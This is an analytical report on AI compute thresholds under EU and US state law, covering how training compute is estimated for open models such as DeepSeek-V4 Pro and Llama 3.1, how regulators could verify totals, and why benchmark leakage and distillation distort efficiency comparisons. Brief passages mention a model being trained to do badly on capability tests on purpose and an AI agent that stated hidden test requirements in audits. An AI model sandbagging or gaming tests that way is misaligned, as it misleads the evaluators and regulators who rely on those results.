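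| One third of the original model's training compute | EU | A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modification |
| 10²⁶ operations | California and New York | Developers must publish a report on each model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

The 10²⁵ figure dates from the Act's adoption in 2024. The other two EU thresholds come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also allow exceptions, so a model that can only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

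The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the EU amended the Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a separate procedure, and says it must do so when technological developments make it necessary.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress could override these state laws, but New York was still preparing to enforce its own in November 2026, when it opened a portal for large developers to register. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit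 developers' computing power (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

### Which computation counts

When checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must count all computation that contributed to its capabilities. For other purposes, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updated the parameters if the model poses no systemic risk.

| Work | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
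|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including text the developer then discards |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
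| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |

Discarded text can add a lot to the compute total. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out most synthetic data because developers can reuse it to train other models, and because the compute behind each sample depends on how many others the developer rejected. The Commission counts private synthetic data anyway, probably because the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in training compute.

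Developers may use the hardware method, the parameter method or any other, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The guidelines give the formula with the factor of six only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. For other designs, developers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, this means counting only the active parameters.

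The 30% margin means that an acceptable estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ may have used slightly less than 10²⁵.

Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and the method they used. If it is lower, they must keep monitoring the total, because any later training they do on the same model adds to it.

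A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Good safeguards are not a valid reason for an exemption. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer.

### Six open models against the 10²⁵ threshold

Rearranging the parameter method gives the number of tokens at which a model reaches the threshold:

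tokens needed = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)

For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, the answer is about 45 trillion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion, about a third of that.

The hardware estimates below assume 40% utilisation. The range for DeepSeek-V3 reflects its mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ (trillions) | Tokens used (trillions) | Parameter method (FLOP) | Hardware method (FLOP) |
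|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 4.1 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49 | 34 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No published hours |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 24 | About 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 52 | About 30.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | No published hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 45 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8–7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 13 | 128 | 17 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |

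Llama 3.1 405B is so far above the threshold that no reasonable change in the assumptions would put it below. DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large are below it by both methods. A generous allowance for the synthetic text that DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large raises its parameter-based compute estimate only to about 1.8 × 10²⁴.

Kimi K2.5 is also probably below 10²⁵, even though its total has to include the pretraining of Kimi K2. Moonshot would have had to do uncounted work equal to about 70% of the compute in the table to reach that threshold.

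The parameter method puts Llama 3.1 70B well below the threshold, while the hardware method puts it almost exactly at the threshold. The lower estimate is probably closer to the true figure because Meta's figures include unexplained GPU-hours, but any of those hours used for post-training would also count toward the threshold.

Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. Franzen reported that it was trained for two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips were H100s and 1.9 × 10²⁵ if they were B300s. If Mistral used B300s as inefficiently as Arcee apparently did, the total would be only about 5 × 10²⁴. A reader therefore needs to know the type of chip, and preferably the token count as well.

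All six models in the table are far above 10²³, and none reaches the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, used less than 40% of that much compute.

Smaller models can be difficult to place above or below the 10²³ compute threshold. Among eight unnamed examples that the European Commission worked through, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters is below it because its developer used only 3.3 trillion.

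The Commission used GPU-hours to estimate the compute for another model, with one billion parameters, and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The figures match those Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, which it trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The parameter method would give about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold and less than a tenth of the Commission's estimate. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which appears far too high for the hours Meta reported.

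### What could move DeepSeek-V4 Pro over the line

DeepSeek-V4 Pro's pretraining is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP short of the threshold. Any one of the following would close the gap:

| Additional computation | Amount needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| Attention and other operations that the parameter formula omits | 3.1% of pretraining compute |
| Further training on existing text | 1.0 trillion tokens |
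| Training on text that V4 Pro writes itself | 0.76 trillion tokens |
| Private synthetic data from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0 trillion tokens generated |

The row on text generated by V4 Pro itself covers much of reinforcement learning. Generating and training on each token takes about eight operations per active parameter. DeepSeek might have kept only a fraction of the synthetic data it generated. If it discarded nine tokens in ten, only 0.4 trillion would have ended up in the training data, about 1% of the total.

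The computation for attention might be enough by itself to put DeepSeek V4 above the threshold. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention added about 7% to the simple estimate of training compute. The addition should be smaller for V4, because DeepSeek designed it to need much less computation for attention. But for at least the first trillion tokens of training, V4 used ordinary attention, which needs more.

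Post-training could add much more. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute for post-training. The same share for V4 Pro would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An older example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

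But not all of V4's post-training counts. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then trained V4 Pro to imitate them on answers that V4 Pro wrote. Under the guidelines, the specialists are teacher models, so the compute used to train them doesn't count. If DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning directly to V4 Pro, all of that compute would count. Two developers could therefore use similar amounts of compute and end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

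V4 Pro is still probably above 10²⁵, because a 3% increase in the estimate would reach that threshold and everything missing from it would raise the total. DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing how many tokens it used in post-training and how much private synthetic data it generated. This matters because a model with systemic risk can't benefit from the open-source exemption.

### When modifiers don't know the original total

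Most adaptations of open models use far less than a third of the original compute. The Allen Institute built Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B. In one stage of its training, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama's own training compute.

If a company that adapts a model can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The lower limit can be far below a third of the original model's actual training compute.

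Zhang and colleagues found no token count for Qwen3.8 27B. If all 27 billion parameters are active, a company adapting the model would reach the fixed limit after about 206 billion tokens. If Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, a third of the original compute would correspond to 12 trillion tokens. A developer that withholds its token count could therefore make the limit for other companies almost 60 times stricter. A company could argue that Qwen3's total is a good enough basis for an estimate, but relying on that guess would be a legal risk.

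### How regulators could verify a total

A regulator can count an open-weight model's parameters itself, but it has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens and for information about post-training and any synthetic data.

Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report both estimates and using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, the geometric mean is 8.0 × 10²⁴, which would put the model below the threshold.

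They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A difference that large should prompt an investigation, but it isn't proof. The estimates for Trinity Large differ by a factor of four, for which Arcee has plausible explanations, and the gap for Llama 3.2 1B is even larger. A developer could also pass the check by inventing two sets of figures that agree. A regulator could make this harder by calculating a third estimate from electricity use.

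Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record how many chips a customer used and for how long, partly for billing. These records give an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work. But a developer could split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need help from other governments.

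Finding training runs that nobody has declared is harder. Erben and colleagues discuss several approaches:

- Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.
- Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, energy data or satellite images.
- Employees could report violations confidentially.
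- Chips could record their own activity for inspectors, although the technology for this isn't ready.

Regulators could also compare a model's test scores with the compute its developer declared. The scores would give only a rough estimate of the compute used, since better methods and data can produce the same scores with much less.

The AI Office has already launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. But it has limited capacity for technical investigations. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. They would use their time sensibly by asking for detailed records only from developers whose models are within a factor of two or three of the compute threshold.

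### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Erben and colleagues make the case for thresholds, building on a 2024 paper that one of them, Lennart Heim, wrote with Leonie Koessler. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which could do more harm. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Before training starts, developers also know roughly how much compute they will use, so a regulator can learn about a powerful model before it exists. And the rules apply mainly to companies that can afford to follow them.

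Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is too unpredictable to support compute thresholds. As Erben and colleagues summarise her argument, small models increasingly outperform larger ones, and better data or training methods can matter more than extra compute. She also objected that the thresholds in the EU and in a former US order had no clear scientific basis and would soon be out of date.

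DeepSeek's models give her argument some support. DeepSeek-V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, roughly a quarter less than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat the base model of V3.2, which came after V3, on most benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is far above the EU threshold, while much more capable models from 2026 are near or below it.

Distillation weakens the relationship further, because the teacher model's training compute does not count. Erben and colleagues reply that nobody can say how much of that compute the student inherits, especially when the data comes from many models. One public dataset they discuss used 17 models, many of them closed.

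They also describe how carefully chosen synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with only about 2% more compute. Small models like this still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects. That is a reasonable argument for using compute to measure general ability, but a model with one dangerous skill could still go unnoticed.

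Sparse designs have a similar effect. If all 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek-V4 Pro's parameters were active for every token, pretraining would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than even the American thresholds. Counting only active parameters is the correct way to calculate compute, but it doesn't capture the benefit a model gets from its other parameters.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by generating several answers and choosing the best. This uses compute after training, so it does not count towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of rules for model developers, because the customer often decides how much compute to use. But the same released model can be more or less capable depending on who runs it, and its training total doesn't include this extra compute.

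The main reply to objections to the compute threshold is that the Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. Compute can therefore work reasonably well for deciding which models to look at first, but it would be a poor way of deciding that a model is safe.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year. None of the six models in the table would then exceed it. The change might suit a small evaluation team, but for almost every open-weight developer, the EU would have to rely on its power to classify models individually.

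### Data size, cost and capability tests

A threshold based on training tokens would be easier for outsiders to apply, because most open developers publish a token count. But it would rank models badly. The Commission's example, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, would rank above Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on less than half as many tokens but with nearly 300 times as much compute. Developers could also lower their totals by switching to a tokenizer that puts more text into each token.

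The European Commission prefers compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. Dataset size is still useful as one of several pieces of evidence when the Commission considers a model individually.

Thresholds based on cost would be harder to apply. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly $7 million. At the price and efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3's pretraining, the same run would cost about $16 million. Regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, then keep adjusting the threshold as computing became cheaper.

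Capability tests come closer than compute does to measuring what regulators care about. But their results can change with the wording of a question, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Regulators also can't use these tests until the model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many tests into one score, so that no single test decides the outcome.

Tests are more practical for open-weight models than for closed ones. A regulator can download the released weights, so it knows it is testing the same model the public uses, and it can train the model further to look for hidden abilities. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the Commission would learn more about the risk from such tests than from a dispute over the last 3% of the model's training compute.

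## Which comparisons between models the figures support

Published figures can show roughly how much compute two models needed to reach a similar score, if both models are well documented and the difference in compute is large. They rarely show why one model did better. A language's share of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model handles that language, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement between releases in a model family.

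### Reaching a score with less compute

If two models get the same score on a benchmark (a standard test) and one used a third as much training compute as the other, it looks three times as efficient. Scores are rarely equal, though, so researchers need to know how much scores usually rise with compute. They estimate this by fitting a curve to many models, in most cases calculating each model's compute from its published parameter and token counts.

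Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered benchmark results for 77 base models, meaning models before post-training, from 21 families. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single combined measure captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, that measure rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

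capability ≈ family's slope × log(training compute) + family's starting level

An observational scaling law uses existing models instead of new training runs. It is useful for predicting how a larger model in the same family will score. It can't explain why one family is more efficient than another, because each family's slope and starting level are just the values that best fit that family's results.

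Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers in a similar way. They used 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and collected many of the token counts by hand. Their model predicts the log-odds of a score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), from compute, release period and developer. They convert a developer's advantage into compute like this:

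compute multiplier = 10^(developer's advantage in log-odds ÷ slope)

The slope was 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute, and Microsoft's advantage over small developers was 1.407, so a small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute to get the same score. This multiplier was 2.3 for DeepSeek, with a range of 1.2 to 4.4 within one standard error.

The multiplier also depends heavily on model size. The slope was 1.096 among the major developers' smaller models and 0.467 among their larger ones. An advantage of 0.7 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 67%, is therefore equivalent to about 4 times the compute for the smaller models and 32 times for the larger ones.

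### What missing figures do to efficiency estimates

A model looks more efficient than it is when its developer doesn't report all the compute used to train it. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, 211 base models account for 770 entries, most of which are versions that someone had trained further. Few developers publish the number of tokens in that extra training, so Mertens and colleagues often had to use the base model's count alone. Where both figures were available, including the extra tokens hardly changed the results, but this may not hold for newer models with much longer post-training.

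Distillation can cause a much larger error. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute listed for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens and leaves out the larger model's training. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, gives an older example, in which DistilBERT used 3% of the training compute of the model it imitated and kept 97% of that model's capabilities.

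Better data can raise a score without any hidden compute, but in an analysis that includes only parameters and tokens, the improvement will look like the result of better algorithms. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) analyses 92 open models and finds that adding facts about data and design to size and tokens improves predictions of their scores by 3% to 28%.

These problems carry over to estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They needed to know how far extra compute moves a model up that scale when the training recipe stays the same, and only three families had enough data: the first Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute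 explained, and the average slope was 0.168:

yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

Llama 2's slope alone would give a 4-fold fall, and Llama 3.1's alone would give a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. An estimate for the whole field therefore depends on what Meta disclosed about a dozen models.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes gains from post-training.

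| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper by Anson Ho and others (2024) | 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Overall guess in the Epoch AI article | All the evidence it reviews | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

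Two models released 16 months apart would differ 4-fold in efficiency if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 40-fold if it improves 16-fold a year. The yearly rate is far too uncertain to correct for when comparing a new model with an old one.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the changes behind a claimed 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest appears to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Their experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, so the result for large models is an extrapolation.

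### Practice for the test

Some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from training on material that resembles the tests. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models with known token counts. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

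After every model was trained on the same practice material, about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions or 200 million tokens of maths, the newer models' lead almost disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. Giving the practice only to older models recreated the original gap.

This may also explain an odd result in the work by Mertens and colleagues. They found that a given score would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first period they studied, which ended in September 2023, as in the last, which began in July 2024. All of the gain, however, had appeared by the middle period, just as developers began to describe putting instructions and answers into pretraining. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it is a good reason not to read the 7.5-fold gain as steady technical progress.

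The raw score matters to someone who uses a model as released, because they still benefit from the model's practice. It is much less useful to someone who plans to train the model further. After equal practice, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

The figures support part of the comparison between Olmo 3 Think 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The two models are the same size, so training Olmo on one sixth as many tokens took roughly one sixth of the pretraining compute. That gap is too large to come from differences in how the developers counted tokens. But the ratio leaves out post-training and the compute used to generate any synthetic data, so it doesn't show that Olmo's methods are six times as efficient.

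### Language share and performance

A language's share of the training data matters when everything else stays the same. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports that a formula closely predicted the error on new text for models trained on two languages, as one language's share went from 1% to 99%. The predictions were less accurate below 25 billion training tokens, because the languages' effects on each other were unstable.

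Published models differ in size and total training data. For example, 1% of Qwen3's training tokens is more tokens than 30% of a one-trillion-token total. The text in other languages also matters when comparing models.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's prediction error on new text in up to 48 languages, with a method that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Their formula replaces the number of tokens in a language with an effective number:

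effective tokens = tokens in the language + sum of (transfer weight × tokens in each other language)

Repeated text counts for less on each pass, and text in another language counts in proportion to a transfer weight. In an invented example, a model is trained on 20 billion tokens of Portuguese and 300 billion of Spanish, and the transfer weight from Spanish to Portuguese is 0.2. The model has 80 billion effective tokens of Portuguese (20 + 0.2 × 300), more than a model trained on 60 billion tokens of Portuguese and no Spanish.

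A version of the formula that used only tokens in the language itself explained 70% of the variation in error, but for the largest models it did worse than predicting the average. Including the other languages raised the 70% to 98%, and the formula then explained 89% of the variation among the largest models. For mixtures it had not been fitted to, this version explained 66% of the variation, or 82% when three of the other languages had their own weights. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also finds that the total transfer from all languages predicts a model's error well, in models of up to 1.46 billion parameters.

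*ATLAS* measured transfer between two languages by training models on equal amounts of each and recording how many tokens they needed to match a model trained on one language alone. It tested 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian. On a scale where 0 means no effect, pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so splitting the training did less harm when the languages shared a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Across all pairs, the benefit to one language did not predict the benefit to the other.

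A language's share of the training tokens can fall sharply without making the model worse in that language. According to *ATLAS*, a developer that quadruples the number of languages can keep the same error in each by using 2.74 times as many total tokens and 1.4 times as many parameters. If the model began with ten languages with equal shares, each language's share would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and its token count would fall by about 32%.

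Even with perfect language figures, a reader would still need tests written in Portuguese or Thai to know how well a model answers in those languages. A model can predict text in a language with low error and still answer questions in it poorly.

### Progress within a family

Even between its own releases, a developer usually changes several things at once. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash on different data and more than twice as many tokens as V3, and gave it a new form of attention and about a third as many active parameters. Its better scores show that the combination worked, but not how much each change contributed.

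Model size can make progress look larger than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The newer model is much cheaper to run, which is a real improvement for users. Its training was only about 14% cheaper.

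Separating the causes of a difference between models takes controlled tests of one change at a time. Türkoğlu found such tests for only 19 of the 73 design or training changes that developers presented as new. Even when the tests are good, multiplying the gains they measure can overstate the combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements and got a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold.

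### Test questions in the training data

Test questions that leak into training data can distort all these comparisons. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked 30 models and found public information about overlap for nine. Four of the developers had released their training data and five had published overlap statistics.

Test questions still leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by showing them a few test questions and letting them continue. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their options and answers. The paper proposes an adjusted score that marks every leaked question as wrong. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 of those had leaked, its score falls from 80% to 70%. This is probably too harsh,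 since the model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. Dropping the leaked questions would give 700 out of 900, or 78%.

A small leak of test questions into the training data can look like a large gain in efficiency. If a model would score 60% on unseen questions but has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test, it will score 64%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, those four extra points are equivalent to 1.6 times as much compute.

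In comparisons between languages, the leaked questions may be in a different language from the test. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, so a model trained on the English questions could score higher on the Thai version without having learned more Thai.

Leaks also tend to favour the newer model in a family, because more tests are already online when its developer collects training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites audits in which an AI agent stated, in 23% of its attempts, hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did.

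Reporting overlap would not reveal every advantage, because a model can practise a type of question without seeing the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format, but had a large lead when the questions were rewritten as multiple choice. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the lead.

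### What would make the comparisons hold

| Comparison | Figures developers would have to publish | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Compute for each training stage, for generating synthetic data and for training any teacher model; compute used to answer the test questions | FLOP |
| Language | Unique text and text processed in every language, with the model's size and total training data | Bytes for text, and tokens for estimating compute |
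| Progress within a family | All of the above for both releases, and results from changing one thing at a time | Benchmark points, with the spread across repeated runs |
| All three | Overlap with each test, the search method, and scores with and without the affected questions | Percentage of test questions |

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used for answering.

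K2-V2 and Olmo 3 32B are suitable for comparing efficiency because both developers released their training data. *K2-V2* reports 70 billion parameters and 12.25 trillion pretraining tokens, which works out to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Olmo 3 32B's first stage took about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The K2-V2 team also tracked the model's scores during training, so a reader can check when it caught up with Olmo 3. If the two were equally efficient, this would happen after about 2.5 trillion tokens, when K2-V2 had used the same amount of compute as Olmo 3's first stage. The comparison is slightly unfair to K2-V2, which was still early in its run at that point, because models usually improve when the developer makes smaller adjustments towards the end.

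A reader can also estimate the compute used to generate K2-V2's synthetic questions and answers. The team generated about 950 billion words of them with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, this took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of K2-V2's pretraining compute. The estimate does not include the compute used to train the Mistral model.

Researchers could compare K2-V2 with Apertus 70B on languages. Apertus is the same size and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. K2-V2's multilingual data is mainly Arabic, while Apertus covers far more languages. Researchers could run the same language-identification program on both sets of data, count the bytes of text in German and related languages, and test both models on newly written German questions. A difference in scores would not prove that the German text caused it, because the rest of the data differs too.

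OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B are the best pair for studying progress within a family. They are the same size, and each was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. Because the data and code for both are public, anyone could train four small models, one for each combination of the two releases' data and designs. At the rate reported in *LinMix*, training four one-billion-parameter models on 32 billion tokens each would take about 930 GPU-hours. However, the K2 Horizon team's tests of data mixtures suggest that the results might not hold at full size.
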